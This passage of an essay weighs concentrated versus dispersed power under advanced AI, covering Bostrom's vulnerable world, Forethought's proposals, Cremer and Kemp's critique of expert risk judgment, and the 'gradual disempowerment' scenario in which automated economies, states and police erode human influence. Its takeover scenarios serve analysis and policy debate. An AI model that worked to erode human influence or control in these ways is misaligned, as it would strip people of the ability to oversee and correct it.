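A technology can be a black ball without empowering individuals. It might give each of two states a strong reason to strike first, or give millions of people an incentive to do a little damage that adds up to a disaster. Bostrom concludes that a vulnerable world might need extremely effective policing to stop individuals and global governance to stop states. One of his examples of such policing is a device that everyone would wear, with cameras and microphones that transmit continuously.

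Competition can be dangerous even without a black ball. Like Carlsmith's locusts, actors who put growth and power first may displace everyone else. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that this could cause a catastrophe even if every AI system did exactly what its owners wanted.

Bostrom's remedy, a system able to watch everyone, could also make a dictatorship permanent, as he acknowledges. Nobody knows whether the urn contains a black ball, whereas governments have misused surveillance many times. A narrower monopoly would often be enough. If dangerous pathogens could be made only from synthetic DNA, for example, authorities could control the companies that make DNA without watching anyone's home. But this works only when a technology has a bottleneck, and Bostrom's example has none because glass and batteries are widely available.

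Forethought proposes intermediate arrangements in which a leading country divides power among several companies, democracies form a coalition with power balanced between them, or all countries share one project. It also thinks the United States and China could agree to slow down, since leaders who are already powerful have little reason to risk a new world order. Each side could probably detect cheating and respond, so both would gain more from continued cooperation than from one betrayal.

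### Whether it depends on who rules

Some people think that the number of rulers matters less than who they are. Under the framework of benevolence, intelligence and power, concentrating power in one wise and well-meaning actor should lead to a better future than dividing it among ten reckless ones. This argument is correct but incomplete. The world might have been safer if one careful government had developed nuclear weapons and then prevented everyone else from doing so.

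It is hard to ensure that absolute power goes to benevolent rulers and stays with them. Althaus and Baumann's work suggests that malevolent people may be overrepresented among those who compete for it. Even a benevolent ruler may have a malevolent successor. If each new ruler independently has a 90% chance of being benevolent, the chance that the first ten all are is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. One bad ruler could make bad rule permanent if that ruler could prevent any further succession.

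Time limits are one response. Forethought recommends that major new institutions expire unless people renew them, and cites Thomas Jefferson's view that every constitution naturally expires after 19 years. Its more recent example is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global communications satellite network. Intelsat began under interim agreements, which helped persuade other countries to join a project led by the United States. Negotiations for a permanent version began five years later.

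A time limit works only while somebody can enforce it. Roman dictators originally held office for no more than six months, to deal with an emergency. In 44 BC the Senate made Julius Caesar dictator for life, but by then it could not refuse him, and his opponents could limit his term only by killing him.

### Who gets to judge

All of these arguments assume that someone can judge which futures are good and which risks are worth taking. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue that leaving such judgments to a few experts is part of the problem. They criticise what they call the techno-utopian approach to existential risk, which combines three beliefs: that people should explore ways of becoming more than human, that the best future contains the greatest total wellbeing, and that the far future matters overwhelmingly. They think that this approach dominates the field and that few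 people outside the field hold all three beliefs.

Cremer and Kemp's main example is a future in which humanity lives sustainably and equitably for a billion years without major technological progress. They point out that this future, which many people would welcome, is an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's original definition because humanity never reaches technological maturity. They also cite a survey in which only 23.6% of philosophers identified as consequentialists, the broader group that includes utilitarians.

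Cremer and Kemp accept that an unusual belief may be true, but argue that relying on one is risky when nobody knows which moral theory is right, especially as the field's scholars advise governments and depend heavily on very rich donors. They also describe "response risk", the risk that measures against catastrophe could do more harm than good. An extreme case would be a worldwide surveillance system set up to stop a technology that nobody ever invents. They recommend studying how catastrophes happen separately from the ethics of human extinction, and giving the public more say through surveys and deliberation.

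Their criticism also applies to any measure of power that weights outcomes by their importance, because the result depends on who chooses the weights.

A defender of expert judgment can answer that a public vote is also unrepresentative, because future people can't take part and may vastly outnumber the living. Members of the public are also poorly placed to estimate how likely a pathogen is to escape from a laboratory. Experts would still have to prepare the options, which can decide the result, as in the earlier example of a chair who sets the agenda. These replies are stronger on questions of fact than on questions of value, because being an expert on viruses doesn't entitle someone to decide how much danger other people should accept.

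### When people lose power together

It is possible that no people will hold power in the future, which debates about who should hold it can miss. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose power without a coup or a hostile AI. It argues that economies and states serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people. Around 60% of US national income pays for labour, and consumer spending equals about 70% of output, so companies need people as both workers and customers. If AI systems did most of the work, people would earn less, spend less and have less influence over what companies produced.

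Governments would also need people less. Governments funded mainly by oil already tend to be less responsive to their citizens than those funded mainly by taxes, and Kulveit and colleagues expect a similar effect where most revenue comes from AI. Automated police and armies would make protest easier to suppress. AI systems could also produce most of the ideas and entertainment that shape what people want.

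An obvious remedy for one of these losses can make another worse. A government might tax AI companies and give everyone an income, but people would then depend on a state that no longer depended on their work. Competition makes these losses harder to stop. A company that insists on human managers may lose to one that doesn't, and a country that limits automation may fall behind its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues think people might stay rich while losing influence, or eventually be unable to afford food and land. They regard a permanent loss of influence as an existential catastrophe in either case.

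If everyone's influence shrank by the same proportion, its distribution among people would not change. This happens in the example of the 100 people who are left with 5% of decisions, and a measure that only compared people with one another would not detect their loss of influence.

The philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, replies that such scenarios include feedback that worsens the loss of influence but none that slows it, and depict societies that slide towards disaster without serious opposition. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. In his view, how people respond to AI will depend on what they believe about it, and fear of the technology might cause a social upheaval before it arrives.

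Jedlička is right that a smooth decline is unlikely, but opposition isn't always enough. Public hostility to nuclear power helped persuade Germany to close its last reactors in 2023, although they could have kept producing electricity. This shows that a rich country can give up a useful technology. But France kept its reactors, and China continued to build more. A country that gave up AI would face much stronger pressure if its rivals' armies and industries depended on it.

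Protecting people from a small group of rulers may also conflict with protecting human influence as a whole. Forethought suggests giving citizens superintelligent advisers to help them defend democracy. If everyone followed this advice without understanding it, no dictator could take over, but people would no longer make many decisions themselves. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, includes a scenario in which people delegate most decisions to tools owned by two companies. The owners would gain this power only if they controlled what the tools recommended. Otherwise, people would lose it without anyone in particular gaining it.

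### Facts, values and definitions

People who fear concentration and people who fear dispersal often disagree about facts, such as how many individuals would use a weapon that could kill millions, whether defences would keep up with attacks, and how soon AI could replace soldiers and officials. Evidence could narrow these disagreements, but AI companies hold much of it. Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to consider requiring companies to report how much of their research AI systems carry out.

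Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same forecasts. Forethought argues that a country should prefer a guaranteed 80% of the wealth that superintelligence could create to an 80% chance of all of it. This makes sense for someone who thinks the first share of such enormous wealth matters far more than the last. Someone who values every additional happy life equally might be indifferent between the two, and so have less reason to compromise with rivals. People also disagree about whether it is bad in itself to live under a ruler they can't remove, even a kind and competent one, and about whether a billion comfortable years without new technology would be a success or a catastrophe.

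The remaining disagreements come from different definitions of power. Stead and Hobbs are concerned with the power some people gain over others, and Kulveit and colleagues with how much power people have altogether, so evidence for one danger is not evidence against the other. The definition also matters when judging a single institution, such as an international agency that could stop anyone from making engineered pathogens but could do nothing else. Power would be as concentrated as possible if measured by the ability to prevent that one catastrophe, but the agency would be weaker than most governments if power were measured by the range of goals it could reach. Two people could therefore agree about everything the agency was able to do and still disagree about whether creating it would concentrate power.
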